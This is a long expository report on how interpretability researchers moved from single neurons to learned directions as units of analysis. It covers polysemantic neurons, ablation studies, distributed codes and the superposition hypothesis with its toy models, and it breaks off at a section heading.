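# The anomalies that changed what interpretability researchers take as the basic units of neural networks

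## What counts as a unit of analysis and as an anomaly

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Researchers start by dividing the network into parts, and for years the obvious part was the single artificial neuron. But InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that pictures built to excite this neuron show cat eyes and whiskers, or shiny car fronts, and no subtle trait common to both. Anyone who expects each neuron to stand for one thing must either explain this neuron away or choose a different unit.

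A unit of analysis is the kind of part into which researchers divide a network. They have changed this unit several times, first to learned combinations of neurons, then to features that several layers represent together, and most recently to pieces of the network's weights.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights or parameters, are set during training and then stay fixed. A neuron is one small step in that calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which, unlike the weights, changes with the input. Neurons that receive the same numbers form a layer, and each layer passes its activations to the next.

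The activations of a layer on one input form an activation vector. For a layer of 500 neurons, this is a list of 500 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 500-dimensional activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* as d = α·a₁ + β·a₂ + …, plus an optional constant. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, a direction that weights them by 0.6 and 0.8 has a value of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A single neuron is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. Because there are infinitely many other directions, a network could easily represent "there is a car here" along one that matches no single neuron.

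Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Its layers don't replace this list. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

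Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream halfway through the layer, after the attention term is added. The attention term sums the outputs of several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A head computes a "query" for the current token and compares it with a "key" for each token it can attend to. The better the match, the more of that token's content the head copies to the current token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It expands the stream into a much longer list of neurons, applies the simple nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result back to the stream's size.

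This layout affects which units make sense. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status; researchers say that the layer has a privileged basis. No such step singles out the axes of the residual stream. Rotating all of them and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would not change what the network computes, so there is no particular reason why a single coordinate, such as the 217th, should mean anything by itself.

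To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it. They run the network on an input, overwrite the part's activation with a value that carries no information about that input, and measure how the output moves. The replacement can be zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Mueller and colleagues write the effect as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

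where m is a measure of the output on input x, z is the part, z₁ its natural value and z₂ the replacement. If a model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 normally and 0.3 with one head ablated, the effect of that head is 0.5.

Ablations give limited evidence about what a part of a network does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a successful ablation supports a claim about the tested prompts and the chosen replacement value, and does not show that the behaviour is located only in that part. A small effect is also ambiguous, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for an ablated attention head, so a head that normally contributes to the behaviour may show no measurable effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

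### Why the network needs dividing

A layer with only 100 neurons, each limited to ten activation levels, would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to examine one by one. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this problem with reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A computer's memory also has an astronomical number of states, but engineers can cope because memory divides into variables that they can understand separately. If the 100 neurons behaved like variables, there would be only 1,000 cases to examine, ten for each neuron.

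That saving is lost when parts mix several meanings, because the combinations come back. Olah and colleagues point out that one connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which researchers can't consider one by one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic assumption, that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input. If a network did use them all equally, it could not be divided into functional parts. The assumption seems reasonable, since a model has little use for its knowledge of chess openings when it closes a bracket, but it could be wrong.

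Each candidate unit has a drawback. A network has few layers, so even slow methods can cover them all, but knowing that a layer matters explains very little. Researchers can test neurons and attention heads one at a time, but many of these have mixed roles. Not all do. Mueller and colleagues describe an image generator in which particular neurons produce trees or windows, which researchers confirmed by switching them off and on. Directions can separate the roles that neurons mix, but there are infinitely many directions, so researchers cannot test each one. Instead, they train a second tool to find good ones, such as a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a long list of directions. A strange result may then come from either the network under study or the tool.

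If researchers choose the wrong unit, "our analyses will be doomed", according to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). The paper proposes another candidate, in which a vector for an item multiplies a vector for the role that the item plays, so the list of units is still growing as of 2026. Hu and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to treat the unit as a hypothesis. In their example from neuroscience, investigators could still read task information from a population of cells in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every cell that was individually selective for it. A study of single cells alone would have missed how the information was organised.

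### Anomalies and their lookalikes

If the unit of analysis is a hypothesis, some results can count against it. In this report, an anomaly is a repeatable result that should not occur if the current unit is the right one.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made "anomaly" an important term. Holland and Lande (2019), in *On the Paradigmatic Force of Anomaly*, summarise Kuhn's anomaly as an exceptional moment in ordinary science that eventually forces a large revision of the rules of inquiry. In Kuhn's scheme, researchers first share a paradigm, a common set of concepts, methods and standards. Unsolved anomalies accumulate until the paradigm enters a crisis, and a new one replaces it.

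Researchers disagree about whether interpretability fits Kuhn's scheme. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field resembled Kuhn's description of a science with no paradigm yet, since its members did not agree even on the objects of study. A 2025 blog post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues instead that the field inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience, has gone through two "waves" within it, and has recently entered a crisis in the second. The post's author works on parameter decomposition, which the post proposes as a possible way out of the crisis, so its selection of anomalies deserves some caution. Strictly, a field without shared expectations couldn't have Kuhnian anomalies, but the definition above requires only that some researchers use a unit and that the unit implies something about what they should see.

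What the neuron in InceptionV1 implies depends on how researchers define a feature. Olah notes that some call any function of the input a feature. On that definition, a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a car detector, and the neuron is not an anomaly. Olah wants a definition that distinguishes the two, and leans towards defining features as the independent units into which a representation divides. The 2025 post lists the lack of a satisfactory definition as an anomaly in its own right, and suggests that many of the field's other conceptual troubles may follow from it.

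Several things can be mistaken for anomalies. The simplest is noise, which goes away when someone repeats the measurement on new inputs or on a network trained from a different random start. But sometimes a result fails to repeat in a consistent way. Hu and colleagues cite work in which independently trained sparse autoencoders learned different individual directions but the same subspaces (the smaller spaces that groups of directions span). One odd direction in one run is noise, but if the directions change with every run while the subspaces stay the same, that is an anomaly for anyone who holds that the single learned direction is the unit.

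A fault in how the tool was trained is harder to distinguish from an anomaly, because it recurs consistently. Early sparse autoencoders systematically underestimated activations, a defect known as shrinkage, because the training penalty that keeps the number of active entries low also rewards small values. Researchers changed the training and kept directions as the unit. The 2025 post counts shrinkage among the anomalies, but under the narrower definition it was a fault in the tool. Scoring tools can mislead in the same way. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated scores of how interpretable a feature is can be high even on random structure. The remedy in both cases is a control, meaning a run of the tool where the right answer is known or where there is nothing to find. Even so, the distinction sometimes becomes clear only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure that a defect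 belongs to the tool until a better tool removes it. A defect that remains after several repairs starts to look like evidence against the unit.

A disappointing result is an anomaly for a unit only if treating that unit as basic implied a better one. Directions could be the right units even if a simpler method did better on a particular task. The post nonetheless counts the mixed record of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks among its anomalies, and suggests that one discouraging paper from 2025 tipped the field into crisis. Disappointing results can change what researchers work on, perhaps faster than true anomalies do, so it helps to keep the two apart when asking why a unit changed.

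### What to ask of each change

Changes of unit are easier to compare when the same questions are asked about each one, namely what researchers believed beforehand, what someone then saw, how they came to see it, and what they tried before giving up the old unit. The old belief is often an ideal that few held without reservations. For example, the essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* begins with a quotation about an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

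The first push to change the unit may come from one of three main sources. The first is a measurement on a trained model that wasn't built for the experiment. The second is theory, meaning an argument from mathematics or a neighbouring science that the unit cannot be right or that another would do better. For example, n dimensions have room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, so mathematics doesn't limit a network to one feature per neuron. Theory can also make the field's core assumptions precise enough to test, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes. The third is a toy model, a very small network trained on artificial data whose true features the experimenters chose. A toy model can show that a method recovers the right answer, but not that large networks work the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues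 concede in a footnote that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in real networks at all.

The last question is whether the unit changed or only the method. The repairs to shrinkage changed only the method. When researchers began to label and connect directions instead of neurons, the unit changed. Other cases are less clear. In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, the researcher Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in the post's argument for decomposing a network's weights, found that it read about as well, and asked why the switch from one to the other should be so fundamental. The post's author replied that the approach keeps most of the older ideas but differs in important ways, and denied ever calling it a new paradigm.

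A change in the unit of analysis can have both empirical and theoretical sources. Measurements revealed neurons with unrelated meanings. The theoretical idea of superposition, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, had forerunners in neuroscience that the 2025 post traces back perhaps to 1997, and a toy model later made it concrete.

The order of events is also hard to recover, because published papers present it more neatly than it happened. *Zoom In* presents its material as three numbered claims, but its historical note and list of contributions show a looser sequence, in which Olah began trying to read neurons from their weights in 2018, gave the ideas as a talk in 2019 and published the essay in March 2020. Neurons with unrelated meanings had appeared, as far as the 2025 post's author knows, in the appendix of a 2016 paper, two years before Olah stressed the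 difficulty they posed. These are only two examples, and nobody seems to have studied systematically how much the history in interpretability papers differs from the actual order of events, but they show that the first sighting, the first worry and the first publication can be years apart. An AI research agent, a language model that plans and runs experiments with little human direction, would learn the field mostly from the neater version. Where talks, appendices and informal notes survive, their dates are better evidence of what prompted a change than the introduction of the paper that announced it.

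## 2013–2020: single neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers who first looked inside image classifiers mostly studied one neuron at a time. They had some reason to, because the layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the neuron axes matter to the calculation. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so if two neurons receive −2 and 3, it outputs (0, 3). If the same pair is instead measured along the diagonal axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), passed through the ReLU and converted back, the result is (0.5, 0.5). Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, a feature with its own neuron can have its own threshold without disturbing other features. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that training aligns features with neurons.

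These networks were convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies the same small detector at every position in the image. (This report calls the whole set of positions a neuron, though papers often call it a unit, a channel or a feature map.) To see what a neuron detects, researchers can collect the photographs that activate it most, known as dataset examples. They can also generate a picture that activates it strongly, a technique called feature visualisation. A program starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes their colours to raise the neuron's activation, with a penalty that keeps the result looking roughly like a natural image.

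The pictures often made sense. *Feature Visualization* (2017), Google Research's announcement of a longer article with the same title, describes how GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) builds from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. The best-documented neurons are the curve detectors, which Cammarata, Goh and Carter (2020) examined in several vision models in *Curve Detectors*. In InceptionV1, these neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When Olah and colleagues rotated the photographs that activated one detector, it stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, using only their account of how the real ones work, and it behaved much like the real ones. These results are strong evidence that a neuron can be the right unit to study.

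### Neurons against random directions

Looking at neurons one by one assumes that they are better places to look than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption. They took images that the network had not seen in training, recorded a layer's activation vector φ(x) for each image x, and picked the images with the highest value of

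⟨φ(x), v⟩

which is the layer's value along the direction v. If v is the direction of a single neuron, this finds the images that excite that neuron most. The team then repeated the search with random v. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, gave the same impression. They concluded that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning, and that individual neurons have no special claim to it.

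If that were right, it would have ruled out the neuron as a unit of analysis in 2013. But the team judged a few rows of images by eye and counted nothing. The images furthest along any direction probably resemble one another, and handwritten digits resemble one another anyway, so a row could look coherent even if the network didn't use that direction.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a count. They assembled images with labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron they highlighted the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and scored the match with each concept as

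IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

If a neuron highlights 100 pixels, a concept covers 100 and they share 40, the score is 40/160 = 0.25. The team counted any neuron that scored above 0.04 as a detector. This threshold is lenient, since 8 shared pixels would be enough in this example, but the team found that networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

They then rotated the 256 axes of a late AlexNet layer at random and counted again. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Since the next layer could undo the rotation, only readability was lost. Smaller rotations reduced the count less. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other image collections and again found a significant drop. For these layers, at least, the 2013 claim looks wrong, because neurons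 were much more readable than random directions.

However, when a neuron passed the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring label, so their method would count a neuron with two unrelated meanings as a detector of only one. Their own figures include a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They described these as generalisations of a concept, which fits the first neuron better than the second.

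### A neuron for something underwater

Work on better pictures of what neurons respond to had already turned up a puzzling case by then. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) noted in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that one neuron may have to respond to very different images. A "grocery store" output neuron, for example, should fire for both rows of produce and a shopfront, and a single optimised picture tends to jumble the two. They grouped the images that excite a neuron into ten clusters by the similarity of their activation vectors, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started the optimisation from each blurred average. This produced one picture for each kind of image, or facet.

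For output neurons, the facets were mostly versions of one thing, such as red, green and yellow peppers. Hidden neurons in the late, fully connected layers, where each neuron takes input from the entire previous layer, could blend different things. The visualization of one looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested calling it a "something underwater" neuron. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such blends in hidden neurons before.

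They offered two explanations, which could both be true. The clustering may have failed to separate the facets, or the neuron itself may have responded to a mixture of things or represented an abstract concept that helps with many classes. They tried two other techniques for tracing which parts of an image drive a neuron, but neither resolved the question.

A broader label was reasonable here, since turtles, divers, whales and sharks have the sea in common. But a vague enough label can cover almost any neuron's responses, so showing that a neuron was polysemantic required an example that no sensible label would fit.

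### Deleting neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, left aside what neurons mean and asked whether the ones that look most meaningful matter most. They scored each neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5. Then they ablated neurons by fixing their activation at zero and measured how much the network's error grew.

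Selective neurons were no more important than the others. In a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095 (1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, selective neurons were no more important either. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods which explain networks through highly selective neurons "may be misleading".

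The result is weaker evidence against treating neurons as basic units than it seems. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, where one would expect edge and curve detectors. Curves appear in images of nearly every class, so a perfect curve detector has low class selectivity but may still be indispensable. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured only class selectivity and that it was unclear whether the result would carry over to features. They did get similar results when they repeated the tests with mutual information, which also reflects information about several classes.

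Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that deleting one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured each class separately. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, deleting a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, deleting the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. The largest of 365 changes will look dramatic even if it is partly chance, so the important control is to delete a random direction instead of a neuron. The damage from deleting a random direction was less concentrated in particular classes.

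Researchers argued for years about whether networks need class-selective neurons, which are devoted to one class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the conflicting results to the reliance on deleting one neuron at a time, which can mislead when several neurons carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a better test, in which researchers penalise selectivity during training and measure how well the network performs without it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters during the first passes through the training data. Whether a network needs a particular neuron is a separate question from how many meanings that neuron has.

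### The cat-and-car neuron

The InceptionV1 neuron from the start of this report is the example that is hard to relabel as a detector of one thing. It is called 4e:55, after its layer and position, and responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah and colleagues made it famous in 2020, but they refer readers to *Feature Visualization* (2017) for a fuller discussion. *Feature Visualization* was one of the main papers presenting readable neurons, and it already contained this counterexample.

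Feature visualisation gives evidence of what causes such a neuron to fire, because the program adds only what makes the neuron fire more. Dataset examples show how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs, including whether a second kind of image excites it. Either method could mislead on its own, since photographs of cars might excite a neuron because of something else that tends to appear with cars, and a picture made by feature visualisation might contain shapes that never occur in practice.

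The content of the optimised pictures counts against a shared property. If 4e:55 responded to, say, two shiny round things side by side, which would fit both eyes and headlamps, the program should have drawn generic shiny discs. Instead it drew whiskers, furry legs and the gleaming front of a car, each in specific detail. The legs are especially hard to explain by a shared property, since they look nothing like a face or a bonnet. The argument still depends on people judging pictures, and there could be some common trait that humans don't notice. But anyone proposing such a trait would have to explain why searching for it keeps producing details as specific as whiskers.

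Olah and colleagues went further with a different example, which often gets confused with 4e:55. Mixed4c, a middle layer of InceptionV1, contains a clean car detector. In the previous layer, wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and window detectors at the top have strong positive connections to it. Its outgoing weights spread the car feature over a number of neurons in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, although one would expect that layer to keep or refine the car detector.

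This is evidence against the idea that polysemantic neurons arise because the network has trouble telling two things apart, since it had already separated cars from everything else before mixing them back in. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. For example, suppose one dog breed produces activations (1, 0) in two neurons, another breed produces (0, 1), and a car produces (1, 1). A later neuron that adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU fires for the car and for neither breed, so two neurons carry three features. The scheme fails when both breeds appear in one photograph, because together they also produce (1, 1), so it is useful only for things that rarely occur together.

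The evidence comes from one circuit in one network, and Olah and colleagues present superposition as their belief about why the mixing happens. They did not count how many of InceptionV1's neurons are polysemantic.

### Why the neuron survived

Researchers still treated the neuron as a basic unit in 2020, and they had a decent case. Many neurons had one clear meaning, and Bau's rotation had shown that this was not an accident. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reported that networks trained to classify scenes and networks trained to generate them both developed a neuron for "tree" without being taught the concept. Defenders could also argue that some responses that look unrelated have a common cause. For example, Zhou and colleagues had found a neuron whose deletion reduced accuracy on the classes ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle, and that neuron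 responds to trade signs on a white background.

Olah and colleagues defined features as directions, but they wrote that it was often most helpful to talk about individual neurons, and they thought the typical neuron was understandable. They distinguished polysemantic neurons from neurons that respond to different forms of the same thing. InceptionV1, for example, has a dog-head detector that responds to heads facing left and heads facing right, because the network builds the two cases separately and then combines them. Responding to different inputs is therefore not an anomaly in itself. To deal with polysemantic neurons, they hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each represent a single feature, or train networks that never mix features. Either would have let researchers keep the neuron as the basic unit.

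Researchers also lacked a better unit to switch to, because the idea that features are directions did not tell them which directions to examine. Szegedy, Bau and Zhou all compared neurons with random directions, and the last two found convincing evidence that neurons were easier to interpret. None of them compared neurons with well-chosen directions, so their results left open whether such directions would be better units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) made that comparison in the early layers of the same network. Sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. They also found extra curve detectors that filled gaps in the family of curve-detecting neurons, which had been the best case for treating neurons as units.

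### Theories in which single neurons need no meaning

A cat-and-car neuron would not have surprised researchers familiar with distributed representations, which connectionists had been discussing since the 1980s. In a local code, each neuron stands for one thing, so four neurons can label four things. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern across the neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Four on-off neurons can form sixteen patterns. A single neuron in such a code need not mean anything by itself, just as a single letter in a word need not. Bau and colleagues expected inner layers to be partly non-local, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that their underwater neuron belonged to a distributed code. Morcos and colleagues cite several neuroscience studies whose findings agree with the prefrontal cortex example in the previous section.

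A code can be distributed without superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Bau's rotated layer has a distributed code, but it holds the same features as the original in the same number of dimensions.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had taken something close to that step for words. They studied word vectors, lists of around 300 numbers that a training program assigns so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Each word gets one vector however many senses it has. Arora and colleagues argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that its separate senses would have had:

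v_tie ≈ α₁·v_tie1 + α₂·v_tie2 + …

They derived this from a simplified model of text in which a slowly drifting topic makes some words more likely than others. In that model, a word's vector is, after a fixed linear transformation, the average of the vectors of the words around it. If a quarter of the word's contexts use one sense and three quarters use another, the overall average is a quarter of the first sense's average plus three quarters of the second's, so each sense's weight is its frequency.

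To test the formula, they paired unrelated words, replaced each pair with a single made-up word, and retrained the vectors. With ten pairs, the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

Recovering the senses from v_tie is harder, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to it. They made all the words share one list of about 2,000 directions and allowed each word at most five of them. A direction used for "tie" then has to be useful for other words too, which pushes the list towards real topics. For "tie", the method found directions whose nearest words were about clothes, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera direction is a mistake, which they say is common for the fourth or fifth direction, and about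 100 of the 2,000 directions seemed to mean nothing. The technique, sparse coding, is a forerunner of the sparse autoencoders whose features later replaced neurons as the basic units researchers study.

By 2016 there was published evidence of some 2,000 directions, most of them interpretable, in a 300-dimensional space of word vectors. This didn't make vision neurons that respond to unrelated things an anomaly. A word vector mixes senses because English spells "tie" the same way for a garment and a drawn match, and the training program gives each spelling one vector. Nothing similar required InceptionV1 to combine cats and cars in one neuron. Researchers also had little reason to expect the individual coordinates of a word vector to mean anything, because no activation function singles them out. Szegedy and colleagues had already remarked in 2013 that such vectors work equally well after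 a rotation, which makes meaningful coordinates unlikely.

### Where the anomaly came from

The evidence against treating neurons as the basic units came from measurements on trained models. Nguyen's team found the underwater neuron while trying to make better pictures. Researchers found the cat-and-car neuron while visualising a network's neurons, and the car circuit by reading weights. Toy models played no part until 2022, when researchers used one to study superposition.

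The theory of distributed coding deserves some credit, though less than its age suggests. It was compatible with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but equally compatible with a network like Bau's rotated AlexNet, in which hardly any neuron is readable. Real networks fell in between, and the theory did not predict where. Szegedy's was the one early experiment that resembled a test of the distributed view, and Bau's count largely overturned its conclusion. The older ideas did help explain the mixed neurons after researchers had found them. The geometry of nearly perpendicular directions gave Olah and colleagues a reason to treat mixing as something that benefits a network, rather than as a defect to train away.

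## 2021–2023: superposition, its toy model and the move to learned directions

Image classifiers had many readable neurons alongside the polysemantic ones, but in language models polysemantic neurons turned out to be the norm. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that Olah helped to found, at first worked around the problem. In 2021 they explained small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP layers, so they did not have to decide what any neuron meant. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out that this no longer works once a model has even one MLP layer, because researchers then have to divide the layer's activations somehow. Dividing them by neuron gave poor results. For example, one neuron in the small language model they studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites)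 and Korean text.

### The superposition hypothesis

Olah and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over dog neurons because this saves neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the suggestion into a general hypothesis. It holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and that the directions are therefore not quite perpendicular. If the features have directions W₁, W₂, … and values x₁, x₂, …, the activation vector is

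h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A later layer reads feature 1 by measuring this vector along W₁. If W₁ and W₂ are perpendicular, feature 2 has no effect on the reading. If they have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1, a value of 1 for feature 2 adds 0.1 to the reading. This is called interference. It causes little error overall if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because two interfering features are then seldom active together. A nonlinear function can also set small false readings to zero. Under those conditions, a small network can roughly imitate a larger one that has a neuron for every feature.

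Language seems to have many sparse features. Elhage's team notes that language models know about several of its own members, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

Sparsity also limits how far superposition can go. A layer can't use all of the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions in its activation space, since several features are usually active at once and their interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero list of numbers from a few measurements. If n features are each active with probability p, the layer needs a number of dimensions proportional to at least

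n · p · ln(1/p)

At p = 0.01 this comes to 0.046n, so one dimension could represent about 20 features, up to a constant factor that the bound doesn't specify. At p = 0.001, it could represent about 145. For a given sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the size of the layer.

### A network whose features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a trained network, so nobody can check directly whether it has more of them than dimensions. Elhage's team therefore built a toy model and made up the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature's value is zero with probability S, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The model compresses this list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

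h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures h along each of those directions in turn, and b is a list of constants, the biases, that can push small readings below zero so that the ReLU removes them. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Importance stands in for how useful the feature would be to a real network, and S controls sparsity.

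In one experiment the model had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features. This is the best a linear model can do, because interference from an extra feature always increases the loss at least as much as storing the feature reduces it. With the ReLU, the model did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. It placed the first extra features in pairs that point in opposite directions.

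### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows why opposite directions work. Suppose two equally important features must share one dimension, each is active with probability p, and the model has no bias.

The model can keep one feature and ignore the other, W = [1, 0]. It then rebuilds the first exactly and always outputs zero for the second. The average of x² for a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and the second feature is active with probability p, so the expected loss is

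L = p/3

Or it can store both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. The ReLU matters here, because without it the second output would be −0.8. Errors occur only if both features are active, which happens with probability p². If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such values averages 1/6, and there are two errors, so

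L = p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3

For p = 0.1, the loss is 0.033 if the model keeps one feature and 0.0033 if it stores both, a tenfold difference. For p = 0.01, the difference is a hundredfold. At p = 1, the formulas give the same loss for both options, but adding a bias makes keeping one feature better. The model can then output the ignored feature's average value, 1/2, instead of zero, which lowers the loss from 1/3 to 1/12.

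The value of p below which the two features should share a dimension depends on their relative importance. If the second feature has an importance of I, smaller than 1, and the bias is again left out, ignoring that feature gives a loss of Ip/3 and storing both gives (1 + I)p²/6. The losses are equal at p = 2I/(1 + I), so a feature one-tenth as important as its partner is worth storing only if p is below about 0.18. As p falls below this threshold, the best weights jump from [1, 0] to [1, −1].

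Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change, as when water freezes. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 along with the sparsity, trained ten models for each setting, and found sharp boundaries like those the theory predicts. In the paper's comments section, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, again ignoring the bias, and found another arrangement for dense, important features, in which the two weights are nearly equal instead of opposite. In some places the best weights also shift smoothly. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. So the boundary depends on details of the model, though several groups confirmed that superposition appears.

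### Pentagons and mixed neurons

With more dimensions, the features formed regular shapes. Elhage's team gave a toy model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each stored feature takes up:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features that form an equilateral triangle have D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each. The measured values clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for four features that form a tetrahedron and 2/5 for five that form a pentagon. Elhage's team thought these shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Redundant or related features distorted the shapes even in the toy model, and real data must be full of such features.

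The list h above has no privileged basis, so the team added a ReLU to the hidden layer to create one. Each neuron then represented one feature when features were dense and several when they were very sparse. At intermediate sparsity, one model could contain both kinds of neuron. InceptionV1 looks like this intermediate case, since it has both curve detectors and a neuron that responds to cats and cars. The toy models also tended to represent features that never occur together as opposite directions, and features that occur together as perpendicular ones.

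Storing features is easier than computing with them, so the team also trained a model to output the absolute value of each feature. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons, so without superposition 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. Given 100 sparse features, the 40-neuron model represented more features than it had neurons. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. A researcher who checked only the inputs that activate such a neuron most would think it responded only to its main feature, and researchers had found neurons in language models that seem to respond to a single feature only at their strongest activations.

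### Changing the network to keep the neuron

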